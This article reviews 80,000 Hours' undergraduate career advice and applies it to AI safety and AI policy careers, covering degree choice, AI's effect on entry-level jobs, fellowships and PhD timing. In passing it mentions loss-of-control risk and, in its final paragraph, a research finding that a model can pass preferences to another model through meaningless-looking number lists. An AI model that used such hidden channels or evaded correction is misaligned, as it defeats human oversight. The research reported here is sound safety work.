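# 80,000 Hours' career advice for undergraduates and how it applies to careers in AI safety and policy

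## What does 80,000 Hours tell undergraduates to do, and on what evidence?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd, then a student at Oxford, and Will MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, founded it in 2011 after giving a lecture on the subject. Todd recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?* that five of the 30 or so people in the room decided to change their plans completely. The organisation belongs to the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Donors fund it, and its more than 50 staff produce research, a podcast and a job board, and advise people one to one. Its founders started with global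 health, but by 2015 they had begun to wonder whether AI mattered more, and 80,000 Hours now ranks risks from advanced AI as the most pressing problem.

Todd wrote *College advice*, 80,000 Hours' page for undergraduates, in 2017. As of March 2026, it contained nothing about careers in AI safety research (technical work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) or AI policy (work in or around government on the rules and institutions that govern AI). To apply it to those fields, a student has to read it alongside the organisation's newer writing, especially its 2026 career guide.

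### Career capital

Most of the advice, old and new, turns on one idea. In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, part 7 of the 2026 guide, Todd defines career capital as anything that accumulates to put a person in a better position to make a difference, or to find a fulfilling career, later on. It has five components:

- Skills and knowledge, which Todd considers the most important.
- Connections: future collaborators, mentors, friends and people who know of jobs.
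- Credentials, meaning whatever proves the skills to an employer. A law degree counts, and so does a reference, a good blog or a programmer's published code.
- Character, such as integrity, humility and sound judgement. Todd thinks colleagues shape it, for better or worse.
- Runway, the length of time a person could live comfortably with no income.

Todd, for example, went to a lot of talks outside his course as an undergraduate. In 2009 this led him to Toby Ord, an Oxford ethicist who was comparing what it costs to save a life in different countries. Ord introduced him to MacAskill, with whom he founded 80,000 Hours. The talks took a few lunch hours and led to a connection that shaped Todd's career. He attributes this partly to luck, but a kind of luck that students can make more likely by attending talks.

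### Exploring before committing

In the college article, 80,000 Hours first asks students what they want from college and names four common priorities: studying, social life, preparing for a career, and learning about themselves and the world. It lets students decide how much weight to give each. For career preparation, it says that because students are just starting out, it usually makes sense to explore and to build flexible career capital (career capital that is useful in many different careers) rather than pursue a single option, unless one already seems clearly best. Few undergraduates have found such an option. College also gives them free time and opportunities, such as internships, that mostly go away later.

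80,000 Hours' *When should you settle in your career?*, part 11 of the 2026 guide, gives a more formal argument using a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays $2 on every pull. The other pays the same amount on every pull, but that amount is equally likely to be $0 or $3. A gambler with a single pull should take the $2, because the uncertain arm is worth only $1.50 on average. A gambler with many pulls should test the uncertain arm first. If it pays $3, he can keep pulling it, and if it pays nothing, he can switch to the $2 arm after losing one turn. Over n pulls, testing first earns an average of 2.5n − 1 dollars, against 2n for always pulling the $2 arm, so testing is better with three or more pulls.

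The guide's career version compares a safe corporate job, taken to donate part of the salary, with an attempt to get into AI policy. Suppose policy work would do twice as much good but the attempt has only a 25% chance of success. Someone should take the corporate job if they can choose only once, but try policy first if they can switch back. How long the attempt may last depends on what the guide calls their "time horizon", the number of years in which they expect their work still to make a difference. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, trying is better only if the time horizon is more than three times as long as the attempt. A three-year attempt needs a horizon of more than nine years, but a three-month internship needs only a little over nine months if it settles the question, which is a good reason to prefer short trials.

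The empirical evidence for exploring is weaker than the arithmetic for it. 80,000 Hours cites a meta-analysis in which athletes who tried several sports before settling on one did better as adults, and a 2021 study in which scientists and artists tended to have their best periods after a spell of varied work. Both findings are correlations, and neither concerns students choosing internships. 80,000 Hours also cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 22,500 people who were undecided about a big life change tossed a coin to help them decide. Those who made an important change reported being 2.2 points happier on a 10-point scale. Because the coin toss was random, this is better evidence than a correlation, but the experiment concerned people already torn about leaving something, and it measured happiness, not whether they found work that suited them or did more good.

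The practical method in the college article is simple. The student draws up a long list of careers that might turn out very well, tries as many as possible during college and just after, and adds a few "wild cards", long shots away from the usual paths. 80,000 Hours warns against exploring finance and consulting out of habit when the student already knows they do not want either. For the trials themselves it makes nine suggestions:

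- one or two internships or summer jobs
- a research project
- talks by people in different areas
- student societies
- side projects and self-study, such as building a website or learning to code
- lectures in any subject the student might take to graduate school
- a gap year before college, with part of it spent working
- applications near the end of the degree to several kinds of job and to graduate school, to see where the best offers come from
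- about two years of something unusual after college, followed by graduate school

Research experience matters a good deal for anyone aiming at AI safety research, but only one item in that list covers it: "Doing a research project as part of your studies or during the summer". The article also mentions Effective Thesis, which helps students choose a useful thesis question, and says that would-be researchers need good grades for graduate school. It doesn't cover how to find a supervisor, how long a project should last or whether to try to publish.

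80,000 Hours justifies the two unusual years with what its 2026 guide calls the "graduate school reset". Nobody expects a new graduate to have a settled career, and a master's or a law degree offers a way back onto a standard path if the experiment fails. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who took a year after a degree in maths and philosophy to try finance (which she disliked, as expected), spend time at nonprofits and talk to dozens of people. She then did a PhD in psychology and later became director of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her story is a useful example of how exploring can work, but 80,000 Hours chose it because it ended well, so a student can't infer much from it about how often such a year works out.

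### Grades, courses and everything else

The college article says that how hard a student should work for grades depends on which careers they want to keep as options. Academia and professional courses like law and medicine call for first-class honours in Britain or a grade point average (GPA) above 3.6 in the United States. Many other employers accept a 2.1, the class of degree just below a first, or a GPA above 3.0. The article gives no source for these thresholds, and an older 80,000 Hours post on choosing a degree put "good enough" at a 2.1 or a GPA of around 3.4, rather than 3.0.

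For students below the top band of grades, 80,000 Hours thinks time is usually better spent on internships, side projects, running a student society and meeting people, because going from acceptable to great grades takes a lot of extra hours. It claims that most people never use 90% or more of what they learn in college, so the main reward for studying hard is the credential. For this it refers readers to its interview with Bryan Caplan, an economist who argues that degrees mostly signal ability to employers, and it admits that his book on the subject is controversial.

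For the same reason, the article recommends taking fewer courses. American students often take as many as they can, but extra courses add little to the degree's value as a credential and leave less time for everything else, including getting good grades in the other courses. It makes exceptions for courses that teach a skill the student will use, open up graduate school or let the student test a possible career.

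Studying hard is still worthwhile in some subjects. Writing, programming, engineering and statistics are useful later, and mathematics is hard to learn alone. History is easier to learn in one's spare time, and languages are easier to learn in a country where they are spoken. A student who only needs to pass a class may as well study only for the exam.

The article advises undecided students to explore, which takes time away from study, and to keep their options open, which for academia means getting top grades. It does not quite resolve the conflict between the two. Because a GPA is an average over the whole degree, a student who spends two years on societies and side projects with a 3.1, and then becomes interested in research, will struggle to bring it above 3.6. For students who might pursue a research career, it seems safer to protect their grades and free up time by taking fewer courses.

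### How good is the evidence?

80,000 Hours calls its college advice "tentative" and says it rests on general knowledge and the experiences of people the staff have advised. It adds, "We haven't yet done in-depth research into this area". That is a reasonable basis for suggestions such as going to talks, where a mistake wastes an evening, but a thin one for precise grade thresholds or for telling students in general to take fewer courses. People who come to 80,000 Hours for advice are also an unusual group, so what worked for them may not work for the average undergraduate.

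The article's only footnote is about whether it matters which university a student attends. Graduates of selective colleges earn more, but those colleges also admit people who would have earned more anyway. In a 2002 paper in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger tried to separate these effects by comparing students of similar ability. They used colleges' admission decisions to help identify similar students. If a selective college accepts two students and one goes somewhere less selective, the two are probably alike even in qualities that test scores miss, such as ambition. Students at more selective colleges later earned about the same as comparable students elsewhere, except that those from low-income families earned more if they attended a selective college.

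80,000 Hours reports this result but still advises students, on balance, to aim for an elite university, though it admits that it is unsure. Its reasons are that employers respect the name, that students meet more talented people there, and that graduates of top colleges dominate certain professions, such as the judiciary. It also suggests that the main benefits may not show up in income, which is a fair point for an organisation concerned with doing good. But a respected name and better connections ought to raise pay, and Dale and Krueger found no general rise. The case for an elite university is therefore strongest for students from poorer families and for those who want to enter a profession that recruits from a few universities. 80,000 Hours says that a good-value state college is a decent option for science students, because the name on the degree seems to matter less in their field.

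### What has changed since the article appeared

Todd's *College advice* (2017) was first published on 21 April 2017 and last updated on 14 December 2020, according to a narrated edition. Someone has probably edited the text since, because its passage on courses links to a fuller case for light course loads, and the most likely target is an October 2021 post listed in EA Forum's *College advice* (the forum is the effective altruism community's discussion site). The article was reissued as 80,000 Hours' *College advice* (2023), in an appendix to that year's career guide. The 2026 guide has no such chapter. 80,000 Hours lists 15 parts and one appendix in the online version, none of them about college. The print edition is a book by Todd, which Qureshi (2026) announced at the end of May in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*.

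The college article still recommends flexible career capital. According to EA Forum's *Career capital*, 80,000 Hours used to give this advice to people who were unsure what to do, but later played it down in favour of whatever is most useful in the highest-impact jobs. The change was under way within months of the article's publication. In *Annual review December 2017*, 80,000 Hours staff reported that they had spent the year getting engaged readers into their "top priority career paths". 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists "People misunderstand our views on career capital" under the same review. A year later, 80,000 Hours counted its failure to update its writing on the subject as a separate mistake.

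By 2026 the organisation had turned against the slogan "keep your options open". In 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan*, Todd argues that it tends to mean taking a generically prestigious job and putting off the hard thinking. He would rather people decide which stage they are in. Those who do not know what they want, most commonly people between 18 and 24, should explore. Those with a reasonable guess about where to go should build the career capital that gets them there fastest. He recommends transferable career capital only as a fallback for people who remain very uncertain and cannot explore any further. For most undergraduates, the two documents therefore agree on what to do first. They differ once a student has a decent guess about where to go, because the 2026 advice is then to aim for it directly.

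80,000 Hours now organises its advice on career capital around three common mistakes, one of which is failing to invest in yourself. Kate, whose story opens the chapter, went straight from university to a nonprofit, soon found that she could not advance, and moved to the corporate sector for several years to get the training she lacked. Todd supports the point with data showing that American incomes peak at around age 50, at more than double their level at 25. The data show that people generally become more valuable with experience, but they don't show which first jobs help most.

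Another mistake is not finding out the most efficient way to advance. Lauren Kuhns went on to a psychology PhD despite her doubts, disliked it, and found that it was little help in pursuing the jobs she wanted. Daniel Ziegler, who could code and wanted to work on AI safety when he left college, emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to get into the field. He spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 key papers with a housemate and practising the main algorithms, and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Todd thinks this approach saved Ziegler several years. The field was young then, so his experience doesn't show how quickly a graduate could get in now, but asking someone a few steps ahead still takes little effort.

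The remaining mistake is waiting too long to have an impact. Spending two years at Deloitte, a large consulting and accounting firm, before joining a nonprofit makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior post than spending those two years at the nonprofit would. The shorter a person's planning horizon, the greater that advantage has to be. In the college article, 80,000 Hours accepts that finance and consulting are "sometimes worth doing purely as a credential". In the 2026 guide, Todd says prestigious options like these are, in many cases, an expensive form of procrastination.

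## Which subject should a student choose now that AI does much mathematics and programming?

In its college article, 80,000 Hours asks students to weigh two things above all when they choose a degree. One is personal fit, meaning how good they are likely to become at the subject compared with others who take it. The other is flexibility, meaning how many options the degree leaves open inside and outside academia. Other things being equal, it recommends the most fundamental quantitative subject the student can manage, in this order:

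1. mathematics
2. economics
3. computer science
4. physics
5. engineering
6. political science, chemistry and biology, which it ranks about equal

Students who prefer a non-quantitative subject can learn to write well through philosophy, history or English, and those who want an applied one can take business or accounting. 80,000 Hours also likes pairing a quantitative major with a writing-heavy minor, such as maths with philosophy, because people who can follow technical material and explain it clearly seem to be in demand in many areas. Personal fit can override the ranking of subjects, so someone who would be mediocre at maths but great at political science should probably study political science.

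The case for fundamental subjects is that moving from them into other fields is easier than moving back. Economists, for example, can switch to sociology or political science more easily than the reverse. Applied maths is probably the most flexible training, since its graduates can work in fields as different as physics, psychology and computer science. High pay usually indicates that a degree gives graduates many options, but petroleum engineers are among the best-paid graduates and depend on a single industry that may be shrinking. In *Which jobs best advance your career?*, part 9 of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, Todd repeats the argument for graduate students, writing that foundational, quantitative subjects have "historically kept more options open".

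The word "historically" is a sensible hedge. Flexibility protects a graduate when one industry declines, because employers in other industries still need the same skills. It helps much less if AI makes those skills less valuable in every industry at once. A maths graduate who could work in physics, economics or software gains little from that choice if AI does the quantitative work in all three.

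### What AI can now do in mathematics and programming

In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity compared AI in mathematics to "an early career graduate student", good at searching the literature and drafting papers. That description was soon out of date. In May a language model settled a well-known problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, appeared in September, and OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems in October.

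In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks' work with the company's model Claude. The original Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about prime numbers, follows from it. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed a month earlier that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. A computer has checked every line of the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code, but mathematicians do not yet understand it.

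AI has also changed more ordinary research. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that AI was very good at software tasks lasting several hours, and that the length of task it could handle was growing perhaps eightfold a year. It now often completes tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Ten years ago 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, and the number of software developers in the United States then rose from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024. Todd calls the question of whether to learn to code "much more ambiguous" today in *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, part 8 of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide.

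AI has advanced quickly in these subjects partly because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, receives a grade and adjusts towards whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can grade the answer immediately, as it can with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests. Two of the top three subjects in the 80,000 Hours ranking have many such problems.

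### How young mathematicians have reacted

In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, the MIT mathematicians Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs about what AI in maths meant for them. They sent an online form to university departments between 17 September and 8 October 2026 and received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students. 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic maths had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of the survey's respondents expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, while 6.9% expected it to make one easier to get. One respondent was thinking of moving into AI safety.

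Brandenberger and her colleagues say their survey isn't a rigorous study. People chose whether to answer, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to do so. But almost all the answers came in before OpenAI published its 700 solutions, so the mood may have worsened since. The question was also about academic careers, which most maths undergraduates never enter. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that people with maths PhDs who leave academia have historically found excellent jobs, and they expect AI safety to need mathematicians. Both work in MIT's mathematics department, so they have some interest in an optimistic answer, but they admit that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction.

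### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the others, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. The revised version (2026), with data on millions of workers up to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%. That means young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones, mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

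The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI. The researchers therefore present their findings as early warning signs and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. They also found that employment fell mainly in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace human work, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help workers.

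A different dataset gives a less worrying picture. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a US household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because unemployment in this group is always higher in summer, it compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. It found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase.

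Both findings can be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a teacher adds to the gap in the payroll data but not to unemployment. Software seems to show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021. Yet Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment among young developers had fallen 20% while software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. A student who picks computer science mainly to get a junior programming job is taking a bigger risk than students did in 2017. Learning to program can still be worthwhile, especially for someone who wants to do AI research.

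### Four tests for a skill

In the 2026 guide, Todd suggests judging skills rather than degrees or job titles, because most jobs combine several skills and AI will affect them differently. He expects AI to raise the value of skills that meet these tests:

- **Hard to automate.** Work is harder for AI to learn if it is messy, with no clear instructions or measure of success, or if the results take years to appear. Starting a company is an example. Law or custom may also require a person, as in court.
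- **Complementary to AI.** As AI improves, people need more of the skill. A tailor of bespoke suits is hard to replace, but better AI doesn't make anyone need more tailors. It does make it more valuable to know which scientific problems AI should work on.
- **Able to meet growing demand.** If AI makes tax returns cheaper, people still file one a year and spend less on accountants. If it makes software or healthcare cheaper, they may use much more of it.
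- **Hard for others to learn.** Many people can become waiters fairly quickly, which limits how far waiters' wages can rise. Electricians take longer to train, and in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, they earn 37% more than the national average.

Todd recommends skills that are valuable today and meet at least two of the tests. He also prefers skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, which seems to conflict with the last test. Personal fit helps to resolve this, because the best skill for a student may be one that most people find hard but the student picks up easily.

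A mathematics student who is good at proofs and hopes to do research has a skill that is no longer hard to automate when the theorem is clearly stated. As AI gets better at proving such theorems, people need less human help with them. Demand for academics may not grow much either, since markets don't mainly determine the number of university jobs. Theorem-proving is still hard for other people to learn, but that is the only test it might meet, and it is worth little if AI can do the work cheaply.

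The same student could use mathematics to choose research questions, check that a formal statement means what it should, or design experiments on AI models. This work is messier, complements AI, and still takes years of mathematics to do well. Demand for it can grow, because small improvements to AI become more valuable as people use AI more. So there are good reasons to stay in mathematics, but the student should take statistics, probability and linear algebra, and learn enough programming to judge code written by AI.

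A politics student who becomes a junior researcher would do a lot of work that is easy to automate, such as summarising reports and writing routine briefings. Getting things done in government is harder to automate, because it is slow, depends on relationships and involves decisions that citizens will want people to make. If the student also learns how AI works, that knowledge should become more useful as AI improves, since governments will have more to decide about it. Demand is less certain, because budgets limit the number of government jobs. Todd says there is a huge need for AI governance expertise and that newcomers can reach the forefront quickly. Other newcomers can therefore catch up quickly too, so the student could stand out by adding something that takes longer to learn, such as statistics, AI hardware or expertise on China.

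On these tests, the politics student isn't clearly worse off than the mathematician, even though political science is in the bottom group of the college ranking. The suggestion to combine a quantitative major with a writing-heavy minor seems better supported than the ranking. Todd cites the economist David Deming, who found that jobs needing mathematical skills, outside computing, had shrunk as a share of employment for decades, while jobs combining technical and social skills had grown most. The exact order of maths, economics and computer science therefore seems to matter less than being very good at one subject and able to explain it to non-specialists.

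### Should students learn a trade instead?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd argues that a student should first consider what skills are worth now, and then how their value might change. He doesn't think a student who could go into consulting should become a plumber just because AI might threaten office work first. White-collar jobs still pay much more than plumbing, so even if their wages fall and plumbers' wages rise, plumbers' pay could take a long time to catch up. He suggests looking for white-collar work that involves more management, social skills or messy problems. For someone who was already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be.

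This argument about pay is reasonable, but it applies only to graduates who get hired. In the Stanford data, employers have adjusted by hiring fewer young people, with little change in base salaries. A student comparing a trade with an office career should therefore look at how many recent graduates get the office jobs they want, as well as what those jobs pay.

The length of training matters too. Todd said in Vox's *How to make the most important choice of your life* (2026) that starting medical school now seems much riskier than it did 10 or 20 years ago, because long training commits people to a future that has become harder to predict.

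### Choosing a degree for the free time it leaves

One recent Harvard graduate chose his major mainly for the time it would leave for AI safety research. He ruled out computer science and statistics because they had too many time-consuming requirements, and designed his own major through a Harvard programme that allows this. He estimates that this saved him hundreds of hours. By his final year, he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was probably about three years away, though he later changed his estimate to five.

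He avoided demanding courses such as operating systems and theoretical statistics, but took linear algebra and introductory statistics, which he thought were obviously useful. He used the time this saved for research supervised by graduate students, part-time AI safety work and getting other students involved. 80,000 Hours recommends taking fewer courses, and he wanted easier ones as well. He still thinks most of his choices were right, but he regrets not taking more advanced statistics, which his current job sometimes requires.

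His reasoning depends on how long he expects his work to matter. A hard course that takes 200 hours uses 0.25% of an 80,000-hour career, but 2% of the 10,000 hours that someone works in five years. Even then, the course makes up for the time it takes if it makes the remaining work just over 2% more productive. Advanced statistics could easily do that for someone who analyses experiments every week, while a course on operating systems might not. A short planning horizon is therefore a reason to choose courses carefully, but not to avoid every difficult one.

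There is also an argument for studying much more theory than a normal degree requires. If a researcher's few best ideas matter far more than their typical work, they may be right to do whatever makes an exceptional idea more likely, even spending half their time on obscure theory that usually leads nowhere. This could suit a few very able students, especially those who expect to have more than a few years to use what they learn. It is harder to justify for someone who would be more useful running experiments soon, and few undergraduates know which kind of researcher they will be. Taking one hard theory course alongside a research project would give them some idea.

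## How can a student enter AI safety research or AI policy?

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but it still divided its time among many problems. Its staff had come to think that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought that AGI would be easiest to influence before laws and norms settled around it, and that their team was too small to cover AI well alongside everything else.

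As a result, 80,000 Hours does little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, a choice it admitted was "taking a bet". One reader objected that a trusted careers adviser covering many problems would be hard to replace, and suggested a separate organisation for AI. The reader added that if AGI were five years away, the world would also need its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work. 80,000 Hours replied that it had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, and that it would still cover work on other problems where that work helps AI go better. Its enthusiasm for AI careers therefore depends partly on a forecast, and a student who doubts the forecast has reason to give that enthusiasm less weight. 80,000 Hours also doesn't think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

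### Which AI jobs need people?

Todd told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the most important and neglected risk is probably loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act on their own. Concentration of power is also at the top of his list. A single company might end up with an AI workforce larger than the whole human one, and a few people could use it to dominate everyone else. He thinks this problem needs many people who understand politics and society. He also wants people to work on engineered pandemics, the legal status of AI systems that might be sentient, and the governance of space.

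Work other than research is also short of people. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers impactful which staff they most lacked, many named operations, which includes management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. Todd adds communications and policy. This is encouraging for students who don't want to be researchers, but Todd was thinking of people who had already worked in business or some other field, and there are fewer fellowships for this kind of work than for research. An undergraduate interested in operations could start by running a student society or helping to organise a conference.

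Effective altruists have misread a shortage like this before. *The career and the community* (2019), by someone working in AI safety, says that people in the movement used to describe good causes as short of talent. Recent graduates took this to mean that organisations would hire them, but they couldn't get jobs because they had few skills, and they became disillusioned.

Todd is cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies pay well, are growing fast and offer projects that require the newest models. But an employee might help speed up the dangers, and might not share the team's aims. For general experience, he prefers start-ups that apply existing AI to important problems.

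A student who wants to do experimental safety research can't avoid the question so easily, because 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* names those same three companies as probably the best places to learn it. Joining a safety team there seems easier to defend than spending years making models more capable in the hope of moving to safety later, though people in the field disagree about how harmful the second option is.

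### What technical researchers need

All the technical routes require some programming and mathematics. 80,000 Hours recommends Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, but thinks programming and practical machine learning (building systems that learn from data) generally matter more than the maths. The other requirements depend on the role.

Empirical contributors write the software for experiments on AI models and run the experiments. They don't necessarily need a PhD. Google DeepMind's safety team once said that, as a rough test, applicants for its research engineer roles should be able to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks. Both tests predate AI that can do a day's programming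 by itself. Students can now have AI write much of the code, so a reproduced paper is probably weaker evidence of skill than it was.

Research leads propose projects, set their direction and manage teams. The vast majority have PhDs, though some people work their way up without one. To enter a top-20 machine learning programme, an applicant probably needs a first-author workshop paper, a third-author paper at a major conference, and references from academics. Few undergraduates manage this without starting early. 80,000 Hours suggests asking for research work from PhD students and postdocs, who are often more likely to reply than professors, and says that some people will need to spend a year or two as a research assistant after graduating.

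Theorists use mathematics and careful argument to work out what would make future systems safe. Someone who could have got into a top-10 doctoral programme in maths or theoretical computer science is probably well suited to this work, but there are fewer jobs. A student can try it by reading about one open problem for 10 to 100 hours, then spending about as long trying to develop new ideas. Now that AI can prove difficult theorems, it is especially useful for the student to find out whether they are good at choosing and framing problems.

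MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about three months. *Stream–applicant matching*, its analysis of summer 2026 admissions, gives the formula it used to score applicants for empirical work. Research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Mathematics, which was part of technical execution, made up 7% of the total. Research in unrelated fields earned 60% of full credit. For most students aiming at empirical work, a serious research project, even outside AI, therefore looks more useful than another maths course.

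A programmer could once enter the field quickly. Daniel Ziegler spent six weeks reading and coding, which led to a job at OpenAI. Todd thinks it also helped that Ziegler put his projects online, where employers could see them. Bilal Chughtai's more recent route took longer. He accepted a place on a cosmology PhD because he didn't know what else to do, and left after a week. He took a job that would improve his programming, studied machine learning on the side and did a series of fellowships. These led to a job at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Chughtai's route is the better guide to what a student should expect now, although two success stories can't show how much harder entry has become.

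### The three-month plan

Todd told 80,000 Hours that people have moved into AI safety within months, usually by following the same steps:

1. Take a crash course in the main problems, the proposed solutions, the organisations involved and the debate about when AGI might arrive. He recommends 80,000 Hours' reading list and the courses run by BlueDot, a training organisation.
2. Choose a broad kind of work, such as research, policy, communications or operations, and some organisations that do it.
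3. Talk to as many people in the field as possible, especially at those organisations. Ask how someone with these skills could help, and what to do next to be in the best position for a particular job in three months.
4. Apply widely, both for jobs and for fellowships, which last from three months to two years.
5. Use any spare time for a project that employers can look at, such as a piece of software or a series of blog posts.
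6. Review the results. Someone with several offers should take the best one and reassess after a year or two.

The plan suits a long summer holiday, and an undergraduate can do most of the first three steps during term. The conversations seem especially valuable, because an employer can tell a student within half an hour that a planned course or project won't help. But a serious attempt takes three months and may not succeed. Todd himself says it is "not an easy thing to do", and the people who have done it that fast are only the successful cases.

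### Routes into policy

In the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours describes four usual ways into policy work:

- Fellowships and leadership schemes, which last one or two years and aim to move people quickly into senior government roles. Some accept recent graduates.
- Working for a politician as a researcher, staffer or campaign assistant. The work is demanding and ties a person to one party.
- Internships and research jobs at think tanks.
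- Entry-level jobs in government departments and agencies, where the first post may have little to do with AI.

Todd thinks it doesn't matter much which comes first, because people can move between them once they are in.

His main example is Elena, who was doing a technical degree and had little policy experience. She read about AI and pandemic policy, went to conferences and contacted friends of friends. During her summer holiday she drove to Washington, slept on a friend's couch and had coffee with everyone she had met. One of those meetings led to an internship in the executive branch. She helped direct tens of millions of dollars towards a stockpile of protective equipment, and at 21 she was working on pandemic prevention at the White House.

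Todd admits that Elena's case is extreme. Few young people were excited about pandemic preparedness, so her enthusiasm stood out, which may be harder in AI policy now. She could also spend a summer looking for an opening, which is difficult for students who need to earn money. Far more students can follow her example by reading about a specific issue and asking people for advice.

Students who don't get a job this way can start doing the work on their own, on a small scale. Jeffrey Ding translated Chinese articles about AI and sent them out in a newsletter, which grew to 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor and has testified to the US Senate. Sneha Revanur was still at school when she organised students against a Californian ballot measure on algorithms in bail decisions. Her network became Encode, a youth organisation that sponsored SB 53, California's law on transparency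 about frontier AI.

Further study is a common alternative, but people often overestimate how much they need. 80,000 Hours finds that people who already have a graduate degree or substantial work experience can usually move into policy after several months of well-chosen reading and networking. Rashida Polk worked as a nurse for eight years before joining the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in technology policy. In under two years, she had worked on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. Most undergraduates don't have that much work experience, so a one- or two-year master's may help them more than it would have helped her.

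### Is there time for a PhD?

Some people in AI policy think that long preparation is now a mistake. People usually plan their careers on the assumption that they will do a fairly steady amount of good each year, rising with seniority, which makes several years of training worthwhile over the following decades. If AI can soon take over AI research, a few unpredictable opportunities in the next one to four years may matter more than the rest of a career. They compare this to March 2020, when some of the most useful people had spent years planning for a pandemic, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. On this view, it makes no sense to spend six years on a PhD before doing anything useful. A motivated person can become an expert on a narrow new policy question in about 12 months.

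This is a good argument for getting close to decision-makers and keeping plans flexible. It is a weaker argument against preparation, since the years spent on pandemic plans proved useful. The evidence that newcomers can become experts in a year comes from people who succeeded, with no count of those who tried and failed.

80,000 Hours argues that whether to do a PhD doesn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives. Its most important reason is that a PhD is only partly a delay, since doctoral students do research, some of it useful to AI safety, and new employees also spend their first couple of years learning. Good personal fit also probably increases someone's impact by more than the delay reduces it. Some jobs require the degree, and a student who becomes convinced that transformative AI will arrive soon can drop out.

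These points show that a PhD shouldn't be counted as six years of doing nothing, but not that timelines are irrelevant. When 80,000 Hours made the argument, it was considering transformative AI by the end of the 2030s, and it now takes AGI by 2030 seriously. A short planning horizon leaves the value of the research a student does during a PhD largely intact, but it can eliminate the value of the qualification at the end. According to data in the 2026 guide, the median American doctoral student finishes 5.7 years after starting the doctorate, so someone who begins in autumn 2027 would typically finish in 2033.

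It therefore seems reasonable to do a PhD if the supervisor and topic are good enough that the first two or three years would be worthwhile even without the degree. The standard should be higher for students who expect AGI soon, particularly if they want to experiment on the most advanced models, which is harder at a university. Many research jobs don't require a doctorate, so it also makes sense to apply for some of them first. Chughtai eventually applied for PhDs again, this time in machine learning, when he had a much better idea of what he wanted from one.

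### How hard is it to get a fellowship?

Fellowships have become one of the main ways into technical safety work, and their formal requirements are often low. MATS welcomes technical applicants with no machine learning experience, as well as policy professionals who understand AI. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), Anthropic's four-month fellowship requires strong Python but not a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning work. Fellows can do significant research. In one project Anthropic describes, fellows found that a model can pass its preferences to another through apparently meaningless lists of numbers.

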